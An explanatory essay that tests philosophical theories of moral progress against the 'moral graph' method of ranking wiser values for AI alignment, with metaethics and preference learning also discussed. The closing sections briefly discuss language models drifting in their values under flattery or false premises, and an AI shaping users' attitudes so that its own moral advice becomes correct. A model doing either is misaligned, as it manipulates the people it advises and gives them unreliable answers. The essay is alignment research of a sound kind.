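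This definition is clear, and it avoids Kohlberg's mistake of treating one moral philosophy as the final stage. But it measures regret against a fixed moral objective. If people in the first town disagree about how much a stranger's interests should count against a cousin's, they disagree about the objective itself, so the formula can help only with the things they agree on. For example, people in both towns could see that reformers who opened up hiring without asking who would then support the old people had looked too few steps ahead.

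## Can a theory of social change judge one person's change of value?

Kohlberg's stages describe how one person develops, but Kitcher, Anderson, and Buchanan and Powell mostly write about whole societies. Their shared example, the abolition of slavery, involved millions of people and took decades. A value transition is a much smaller change, in which one person starts choosing by a different value in a given kind of situation. Participants in the moral graph trial judged such changes in a few minutes. A theory that works well for abolition might still be useless for judging whether a parent who stops nagging has adopted a better value.

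### What differs at the smaller scale

Musschenga and Meynen divide a morality into four parts: its values and rules, the feelings and motives people act from, their actions and habits, and the institutions that embody it. They assume these parts depend on one another, so moral progress should show up in all of them. Abolition eventually changed all four. A parent's new approach to homework changes no institution, and in the trial it didn't have to change anyone's habits either, because the person in the story was fictional.

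The results of a small change are also harder to follow for long enough to judge it. People were still arguing over the results of British emancipation decades after it began in 1834. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (Bodlović and Kudlek, 2024) describes individual moral progress as an improvement in a person's moral capacities that is durable, more than superficial and irreversible. "Irreversible" seems too strict, since a man who learned patience and lost it again after a bereavement was still better for a while. But an improvement should last longer than an evening, and the narrator who gave up discipline for curiosity drew a general conclusion from a few hours of reading about astronomy.

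Judging too early can also make a good change seem bad. Musschenga and Meynen point out that a process can be progress even if some of its steps are worse than what came before. A mother who drops the homework routine may face a chaotic month before her son finds anything he wants to learn.

The small scale has the advantage that the change is easy to undo. A mother can drop a homework routine for six weeks, bring it back for six weeks and compare, which no country could do with slavery. The comparison will be rough, because her son will be older by the second period and he is a single case.

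The change mostly affects the boy, who is badly placed to object. Escaped slaves could testify to strangers and organise with one another, but a ten-year-old who dislikes how his mother treats him can usually complain only to her. The trial's participants were adults, so no child of his age said whether discipline or curiosity was wiser.

It is also less obvious what would count as failure when one person's values change. A country can repeal a reform, and historians can check what its supporters predicted. For a single person, the trial's definition of "wiser" supplies a fairly good test. If a mother has learned to choose by curiosity and finds that she still needs discipline when her son won't work, then curiosity wasn't wiser for her in that situation. *Human Moral Learning*, an outline by Meaning Labs, the group behind the method, describes four steps in a person's change: she has a working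 set of values, notices in a hard situation that it is inadequate, goes through a period of learning, and arrives at values she recognises as upgrades. A useful fifth step would be to ask her a year later whether she still sees them as upgrades.

### Can one person make moral progress at all?

Some philosophers think not. Sauer and colleagues cite Ruth Macklin, who held that moral progress is social by nature, so the term applies to institutions, practices and periods of history but not to individuals. Other philosophers, including Buchanan and Powell, think that societies progress when the beliefs or behaviour of enough of their members improve, so individuals must be able to improve first. Ordinary usage supports the idea that individuals can improve. Sauer and colleagues mention a father who learns to be more patient with his children, and few people would hesitate to call that an improvement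 in him.

Kitcher means his account to cover individuals. His abstract in *The Munich Lectures in Ethics 2019* (Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice, 2019) starts from the idea that both individuals and societies can make moral progress, and that each depends on the other. In *Naturalising Kant* (2022), he adds that people who can't hold the conversation he recommends can simulate it, following the same rules. A mother lying awake, for example, could ask herself what her son and his teacher would say.

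A simulated conversation is much weaker than a real one, because the son in her head can only say what she can imagine. Julia Hermann reports in Justice Everywhere that Kitcher told her moral insight is collective. Schinkel and de Ruyter (2017), in *Individual moral development and moral progress*, think instead that an adult's moral progress is more a personal project than a collective effort. They are probably right about a man trying to control his temper, but they are less convincing about a parent's values, because someone else has to live under those.

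A small change is also easier to judge in one respect. Bina notes that causes and effects are easier to connect in local, short-term comparisons than in judgements about a whole civilisation, where too many things vary at once. A comparison of one family before and after a change of routine is very local.

Bina distinguishes moral development, which researchers can describe without approving of it, from moral progress. He takes development to concern individuals and progress, typically, to concern whole societies. But this confuses the difference between describing and judging with the difference between a person and a society. A historian can describe a shift in a society's values without praising it, and a friend can praise a change in one person. Schinkel and de Ruyter define individual progress as development that people judge to be good by fairly stable criteria, which they keep discussing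 and revising. Bina's own framework also allows someone to compare a person's character at two times.

So one person can still make progress, even though development and progress differ. But a mother can't call her change progress just because she has developed. To meet the requirement of stable criteria, she can use standards she held before the change. If she always wanted her son to manage on his own by eighteen and not to dread coming home, she can judge the new routine by those two standards.

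A better reason to doubt that the theories fit the trial is that most writers on moral progress use a narrow sense of morality. Musschenga and Meynen distinguish this sense, which covers how people treat others, from a broad one that also covers a person's ideals for her own life. The narrator swapped routines for astronomy, which affected nobody else, so in the narrow sense this was not a moral change. Kitcher's account is a little wider, because he thinks ethical principles also help with conflicts among a single person's desires. For all three accounts to apply, the example has to be someone whose change affects others, such as a parent.

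### One mother, three accounts

Suppose a mother has made her son do his homework at a fixed hour, with no computer until he finishes. She comes to value curiosity over discipline, and starts looking for what interests him and building on it. The table lists the conditions for this to count as progress under each account, and compares them with the trial run by Klingefjord and colleagues.

| Account | Evidence needed | Did the researchers collect it? | Could they have? |
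|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher | Someone had a justified complaint about the old routine, and the boy, his parents and his teacher can all accept the new one | No. Adults judged the story separately, and the only complaint in it was the narrator's, about the narrator's own life | Partly. They could have asked children and teachers, but a real conversation among them would take much longer |
| Anderson | The mother tried the change and could have found that it failed, and the boy could object without penalty | No. The interviewer sometimes asked for personal stories, but nobody compared family life before and after | Not in one session. They could have collected real transitions and followed some families for months |
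| Buchanan and Powell | She reasoned with good facts, heard opposing views and guarded against bias, and her motives or conduct improved | Mostly not. Participants differed in their politics, but saw no facts about consequences and no story for the other side | Yes for the facts and the opposing story, which would be cheap. Her conduct would need a follow-up |

Kitcher's account requires her to know what the problem was. He writes in a lecture abstract that a situation can be a problem even if few people recognise it, and that general agreement about a problem can be mistaken. The parent in the trial's question thinks the problem is a disobedient boy. The boy may think it is the homework, and a teacher might discover that he can't follow the worksheets. Participants in the trial didn't look into this, because GPT-4's story already included an account of what was wrong with discipline. Even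 if every participant agreed that the narrator had been exhausted, their agreement would not be evidence about the boy's situation.

Anderson's concern with power and bias fits a family quite well, because the mother makes the rules and has her own interests. She could come to favor curiosity because she is tired of arguing every evening, or discipline because she wants a quiet house. Her change is therefore better evidence of learning if it made her life harder. An interviewer could quickly check this by asking which approach was easier for her.

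Parents could also test GPT-4's claim that curiosity drives achievement better than discipline alone. A mother could write down a prediction, such as that within two months her son will start some work without being told, and then see whether he does. GPT-4 also writes in its notes for the story that people often achieve great things in subjects they are curious about, but this is poor evidence because disciplined people often do too.

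Buchanan and Powell's best-known kind of progress, greater inclusivity, doesn't fit this case, because the boy mattered to his mother both before and after her change of value. Other types on their list might fit, such as better moral reasoning or a better understanding of the virtues. But they suspect that better concepts and reasoning are moral progress only if they lead people to comply better with moral norms or to have better motives or virtues. On that view, a mother who understands achievement more deeply but still shouts at her son every evening has gained insight without making moral progress. At most, the trial measured whether people recognised the insight.

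The three accounts could also disagree about the same family. Suppose that after a term the boy is happier and builds model rockets, but his homework is still undone and his teacher objects. Kitcher would have to say that the problem is unsolved, because the teacher can't accept the result. Anderson could say that the mother has learned something, including that her prediction about homework was wrong. Buchanan and Powell might see an improvement in her motives. These are all judgements about one boy, but an arrow in the moral graph is a claim about what is wiser whenever motivation is an issue. To support it, researchers would need many families, including those who went back to discipline.

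### When good steps don't add up

Even if researchers did follow many families, and each mother had good evidence that her change was an improvement, it would not follow that society was improving too, because there is little evidence that individual improvements reliably add up to social ones. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the popular idea that moral progress often happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs, and conclude that the available evidence supports none of its empirical assumptions. Rehren and Sauer (2024), in *Another Brick in the Wall?*, argue that moral education often does more to keep a society's morality stable than to change it, and that any change it does bring may well not be progress.

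Part of the reason may be that people die and their children start again. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, gives institutions a large role because they let a society store its improvements, pass them on and build on them. An AI trained on a moral graph would be such an institution. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that a chatbot can be in conversation with hundreds of millions of people, a moral situation no human has faced. Such a chatbot could very quickly spread a good value, but also one that works only while few people hold it.

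Discipline and curiosity could turn out like that. In an imagined class of 30 pupils, the teacher can cover more when everyone has done the homework, and each child's schooling has a score. A boy who drops homework to follow his interests gains 2 points, but the lessons slow down and each of his 29 classmates loses 0.1. His mother correctly sees that he is better off. Once all 30 families have made the same change, each child has gained 2 points and lost 2.9, ending 0.9 points worse off than at the start. No mother has a reason to go back alone, because her son would lose 2 points. If an interviewer asks whether she still needs discipline, each mother can honestly say no.

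All of these changes would meet the trial's definition of a gain in wisdom. Kitcher's conversation might reveal the mistake because the other pupils' families would take part, but an interview about one person's story would not reveal it.

Klingefjord and colleagues themselves describe a similar trap. Competition may push a model that faithfully helps its user win votes to develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage the public's shared sense of what is true. They offer this as a reason to train AI on people's values instead of having it do what its user wants. But values can produce the same trap if researchers ask each person about them separately.

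After participants have said whether the narrator became wiser, it would help to ask whether they would still think so if every family in the school made the same change. This question is close to Kant's idea, which Kitcher borrows in *Naturalising Kant*, that people should see themselves as making laws together for a community they all belong to. Participants may not foresee the slower lessons, so some of them should also hear from a teacher.

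Judging one household at a time can also make real progress look like a mistake. In imperial China, a mother who feared for her daughter's marriage prospects could reasonably have thought it wiser to bind her feet. Reformers addressed this problem by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

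## Does asking for the wiser value commit an AI developer to one theory of ethics?

A mother who gives up a homework routine can think she has improved without a view on what moral improvement ultimately is. A developer who trains an AI on hundreds of people's judgements about which value is wiser has more to decide, including whether those judgements can be correct and how to combine them when they conflict. These are partly questions of metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether they can be true. A developer can use the word "wiser" without answering many of these questions, but turning people's answers into a ranking is less neutral between theories of ethics.

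### What progress consists of

Moral realists measure progress by closeness to the moral truth, and Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes an empirical case for their view. He uses "liberalism" broadly, to mean a view that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Much of the world has moved towards liberalism in this sense. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country, and Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer thinks changed values are part of the reason, since respectable men no longer kill one another over insults, as US Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804. He argues that emotions, culture and genes can't explain such a long movement towards one coherent outlook. He thinks people are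 slowly recognising moral truths by intuition, much as they recognise mathematical truths.

Other realists think moral facts are ordinary facts about the world and can cause events. Nicholas Sturgeon suggested in 1985 that opposition to slavery grew strong in the English- and French-speaking world partly because slavery in the American colonies was worse than most earlier slavery. Joshua Cohen later argued that slavery's injustice helped end it, because a system that violates people's basic interests provokes resistance. An opponent will say that the whippings and separated families explain the resistance, and that calling them unjust adds nothing to the explanation.

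Constructivists hold that a proper procedure of reasoning produces moral truths, so a change is progress if the procedure would lead to it. Lane reads Kitcher's ideal conversation as such a procedure.

Antirealists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of human attitudes, can still call a change progress if it is an improvement by standards people hold. Sauer, who defends this view in *Moral Teleology*, compares norms and values to headlights, which light only a short stretch of road at a time but are enough for a whole journey. He thinks the main reason to believe in independent moral facts is that societies seem to start out disagreeing and end up agreeing. He replies that the evidence shows broad moral agreement across cultures and periods from the start, so there is no convergence to explain. This is hard to reconcile with surveys in which nearly all Swedes and hardly any Nigerians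 say society should accept homosexuality, unless the two groups are applying shared values differently.

From the inside the dispute changes little, since a realist has to start from what seems right to her, as an antirealist does.

### Steps that need no final rule

Klingefjord and colleagues take their idea of a gain in wisdom partly from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor describes a man who isn't sure he loves a woman, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Then he realises that people can. He knows his new view of himself is better than the old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he needs no theory of love to know this. Taylor calls such a step an epistemic gain, and a person can also make one by noticing something the old view left out.

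Ruth Chang argues that people can weigh values as different as honesty and tact because a more comprehensive value, often one without a name, includes both and determines how much each counts in a given case. Edelman and colleagues suggest that here the more comprehensive value is respect for the person one is talking to. Someone who cares about respecting her friend can see when she owes him the blunt truth and when it would only be cruel.

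Klingefjord and colleagues conclude from these ideas that moral learning is a "locally-justified transition" from one set of values to another. It needs no ultimate rule, such as Kant's categorical imperative or an instruction to maximise pleasure.

This is plausible when a step loses nothing. Steps that give something up are harder to justify by comparing only the two values involved. Suppose three values score from 1 to 3 on honesty, kindness and courage. Value A scores 3, 2 and 1, value B scores 1, 3 and 2, and value C scores 2, 1 and 3. Moving from A to B raises kindness and courage but lowers honesty. Moving from B to C, and from C back to A, also raises two scores and lowers one. A good writer could present each step as the correction of an oversight, and someone who accepted all three would be back where she started. To know whether any step was an improvement, she has to know how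 much honesty a gain in kindness is worth. Chang's comprehensive value is supposed to determine this, so the method depends on there being one.

Taylor accepted that reasoning of this kind has to start from something the other person already cares about, but he didn't think this was much of a restriction. He observed that even the Nazis rarely attacked the ban on murder directly. They made excuses that other people can examine, such as the claim that their victims weren't really human.

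### Can local steps reach the end of slavery?

The three people who wrote the moral graph paper also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that preferences alone make the turn against slavery look arbitrary, and this objection relies on the idea that "more general moral principles" support the change. That sounds like an appeal to the kind of universal rule that the earlier paper did not use.

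The two papers are partly compatible, because a principle can be general without being ultimate. A planter who prided himself on looking after his slaves might come to see that nobody lives well at another person's mercy, and so reach the idea of universal dignity by correcting his own idea of care. A planter who simply enjoyed being master had no such idea to correct. If abolition was progress by a standard that applies to him too, the reason has to come from something other than a change in his own values.

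Edelman and colleagues look for such reasons when they discuss shared norms, rather than the individual values that the earlier paper dealt with. They mention theories that justify a norm by mutual self-interest, by what follows from some universal standpoint, or by reasons that no one could reasonably reject. They don't choose among these theories, but the choice matters for slavery. If norms rest on mutual self-interest, a group strong enough to enslave another may have little reason to stop. The third theory rules slavery out, because the enslaved people could reasonably reject the reasons given for it.

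These developers also promise not to impose any single vision of human flourishing. They can keep that promise to a monk and a footballer, who could both live as they liked under a norm of universal dignity, but not to someone whose idea of a good society includes masters and servants. This is roughly the position of political liberals, who leave people free to choose how to live within limits that treat everyone as an equal. A developer has good reason to accept those limits, but they are a moral commitment that a critic may ask the developer to defend.

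Klingefjord goes further on his *Wise AI* page, where he says he wants an AI that "honors what is noble and great in human life". Anyone who builds such an AI has to decide what is noble.

### What the definition rules out

The trial's definition covers only when a person *considers* one value wiser than another, and leaves open what would make her opinion correct. A realist can accept the definition and add that she may be wrong about the moral facts. A constructivist can add that a proper procedure might overturn her view. An antirealist can add that she may be wrong about what her own standards imply. The definition is useless only to someone who thinks that no change in values is ever an improvement, even by the person's own standards. Klingefjord and colleagues reject that view at the outset, saying that people's values "change productively over time".

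Edelman and colleagues define a *value* more restrictively, as something a person attends to because she thinks attending to it is part of living well. They class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule and replace it with a value about finding people with more wisdom and life experience. But many believers think abortion is wrong because God forbids it, whether or not obedience makes anyone's life better. A follower of Kant would say something similar about keeping a promise. Both could describe their duty as part of living well, but this would misstate their reason for it. Edelman and colleagues compare a theory of values to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone says, but their own theory has no way to express "because God forbids it" as the reason for a value.

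A developer also needs a premise linking "people consider this value wiser" to "an AI should act on it". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, raises this objection to every method that learns values from data, relying on David Hume's observation that no set of facts about what people do entails what they ought to do. He argues that moral realism doesn't supply the premise, because realists disagree about what the moral facts are and can't say how anyone would know that a system had found them. Constructivists, he says, have to pick a procedure, and they disagree about which one.

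The moral graph is somewhat better evidence of which values are wiser than a record of what people clicked on, because participants were at least judging what is better. But someone still has to explain why their judgements deserve trust.

### What the stories bring in

GPT-4 built each story on something that both values were "really about". Isaiah Berlin, who thought that human values are plural and often have no common measure, would have said that many pairs of values have nothing like this in common. The researchers reduced this problem by pairing only values that could plausibly be versions of each other. But a language model told to find something in common will nearly always find something.

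In the example about discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 also gave only one kind of reason. Its notes describe the achievement that comes from curiosity as "even more fulfilling", and its story calls curiosity more enjoyable and sustainable. Utilitarians could accept these reasons, and so could followers of Aristotle, who thought ethics was about living well. But a Kantian would say that a boy's enjoyment has little to do with whether he should do his homework.

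Nothing in the researchers' account suggests they told GPT-4 to appeal to enjoyment, so they could easily test how much that appeal mattered. They could generate several versions of each story, one appealing to the person's well-being, another to duty and another to what she owes other people. If most participants approve of a change only in the well-being version, the arrow reflects a theory of what makes a life go well. If most approve in every version, people with different moral theories could accept the change.

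### Is wisdom more like height or like taste?

For a realist, the majority vote behind an arrow is good evidence only if people are right more often than they are wrong. Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 15 people vote independently on a question that has a correct answer, the majority is right about 79% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 21% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Huemer thinks that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge, and that some moral knowledge takes skill and careful reflection. A realist who agrees should hesitate to rely on the votes of people who have just read a short story.

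Constructivists like Kitcher would want everyone affected to accept the change after discussing it, so a majority of separate votes wouldn't satisfy them either. Antirealists can accept that the vote shows what most of these Americans consider an improvement, but this result gives the people who were outvoted no reason to change their minds.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that where the arrows form a loop, developers might split the AI into separate personalised models or hold a vote. Separate models suit antirealists particularly well, since they make sense if each side is right by its own standards. A realist would find them odd, just as it would be odd for schools to use different geography books for people who disagree about the shape of the earth.

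The ranking is the part that depends most on metaethics. The definition makes "wiser" relative to a person, like taste, but PageRank treats it like height. If Alice votes for Betty's value as wiser than her own, and Betty votes for Carla's, PageRank passes Alice's vote on to Carla's value. That inference works for height, because if Betty is taller than Alice and Carla is taller than Betty, then Carla is taller than Alice. But if Alice prefers Betty's cooking to her own and Betty prefers Carla's to hers, Alice may still dislike Carla's.

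A realist has a good reason to treat "wiser than" like "taller than", because if realism is true, Alice and Betty are judging the same fact. An antirealist can do the same only if Alice and Betty have similar standards. Sauer's claim that people agree widely about basic values would help the antirealist if it holds for values as specific as those on the cards. Researchers could test this by asking people like Alice to judge values two or three arrows away from their own.

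PageRank also gives every value a score, so nearly any two values in the same context end up one above the other. Chang has argued that two things, such as Mozart and Michelangelo, can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such things "on a par". The graph allows for this, since it has no arrow between curiosity and family life, but ranking by score loses that information.

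A developer could avoid most of these commitments by using the arrows without the scores. The AI would then prefer one value to another only where people had compared the two directly. This would give it less guidance, because 100 arrows cover few of the possible pairs.

### Methods that never mention wisdom

The alternatives to asking for the wiser value aren't neutral either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, so a developer who chooses a method is also choosing an idea of what values are.

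In preference learning, the most common method, raters choose between two answers from an AI. Developers then train a reward model that gives each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If 60% of choices favour A, the gap between the scores is about 0.4. This is true whether every rater wavers and picks A six times in ten, or 60% of raters are certain that A is right and the rest are certain that it is wrong. An AI that learns to maximise the score will favour A in both cases. The moral graph's majority rule has the same weakness, but the graph at least keeps the reasons that people voted on.

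Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the method to preferentism, the view that satisfying people's preferences is a good stand-in for their welfare. Economists distinguish the preferences people reveal by their choices from those they would have if they were rational and well informed, and raters supply only the first kind. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman made the related complaint that people can express a preference only among the options they are given.

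A developer can use preference learning without believing in preferentism, for example because she thinks her raters have good judgement. But if a rater comes to regret earlier choices, nothing in the old or new answers shows that the change was moral learning. The developer can only average the two sets of answers or keep the new ones.

Another approach is to let the public vote on principles, as Anthropic did when it asked people to help pick rules for its chatbot. People who disagree about ethics can vote for the same principle, but often only because it is vague. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a rule telling the AI to choose the response with the most good qualities. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both support that rule, and the AI then has to work out what is good. Edelman and colleagues describe an AI that is told to be helpful and then asked for the answers to a take-home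 exam. It might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. If voters have agreed only on the word "helpful", the model's training determines which theory of helpfulness it follows.

A developer could even tell a model to judge its own answers by whether they are wise, without consulting the public. Klingefjord and colleagues thought this might work, but objected that nobody would then know the model's values. The *Wise AI* page nevertheless describes a tool that automatically picks the wiser of two responses to a moral situation.

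The moral graph's advantage over all of these is that its assumptions are visible. A critic can read the card, the story and the vote behind an arrow and say what is wrong with them.

### Development or drift?

An AI's values can also change after training, and so can its users' values. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes that someone would endorse on reflection from changes that come from pressure or manipulation. Researchers have become quite good at measuring change, but their measurements don't distinguish the two kinds.

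*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the values it shows in dialogue. For each of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence, it records whether the model encourages the value (+1), discourages it (−1) or is neutral (0), and adds up the differences between the stated and shown scores. A model that claims to encourage benevolence but ignores it in dialogue is one point away from its stated values, and so is a model that claims to be neutral about benevolence but acts on it, though most people would think better of the second model.

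*Model vs. User* (2026) tracks three models through conversations in which two values compete, such as self-direction and security. The balance often shifted between the first turn and the last even when nobody steered the model. When the researchers steered a model towards a value it didn't favour by default, some methods ended with a drift in the opposite direction. The measurements would look the same whether a model that drifted back was returning to a considered view or had failed to take in a good reason.

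Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* proposes that developers stop treating people's preferences as fixed targets. Because people form their preferences partly through using technology, the paper treats alignment as the problem of governing how those preferences change over time. This describes the situation well, but developers who govern these changes need some idea of which ones are good, so they still face the questions that the moral graph was meant to answer.

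Spizzirri thinks the main danger is closure, when a specification of values stops responding to the life it governs. By his standard, a moral graph would be closed even if developers rebuilt it every year, since the AI would follow a fixed graph in between. In his example about consent, a developer trains an assistant to get users' approval before it acts. Users come to trust it so deeply that they approve things they would once have refused, so explicit approval no longer guarantees a free choice. A fixed rule about approval doesn't account for this, but an AI that kept revising its idea of consent along with its users might learn to accept manipulated consent. An open approach allows drift as well as development, and Spizzirri grants that nobody yet knows whether it can work.

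*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) recounts Klincewicz and Frank's argument that any AI that gives moral advice must implicitly take a side on whether moral properties exist independently of human minds. If its designers are realists without a reliable way of finding moral facts, the AI may mistake bias for fact. The problem for antirealist designers is that, if human attitudes determine what is right, an AI that shapes those attitudes can make its own advice correct.

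Researchers could still test for one kind of drift without taking sides between theories of ethics. Some users could give a model a relevant fact it had overlooked, while others only repeat their demand ten times, flatter the model, or make a fluent argument that rests on a factual error. A model that shifts its position as much in response to flattery or a false premise as to the overlooked fact is drifting, and realists, constructivists and antirealists can all agree on that. The same comparison would work for people who change their minds while talking to a chatbot.
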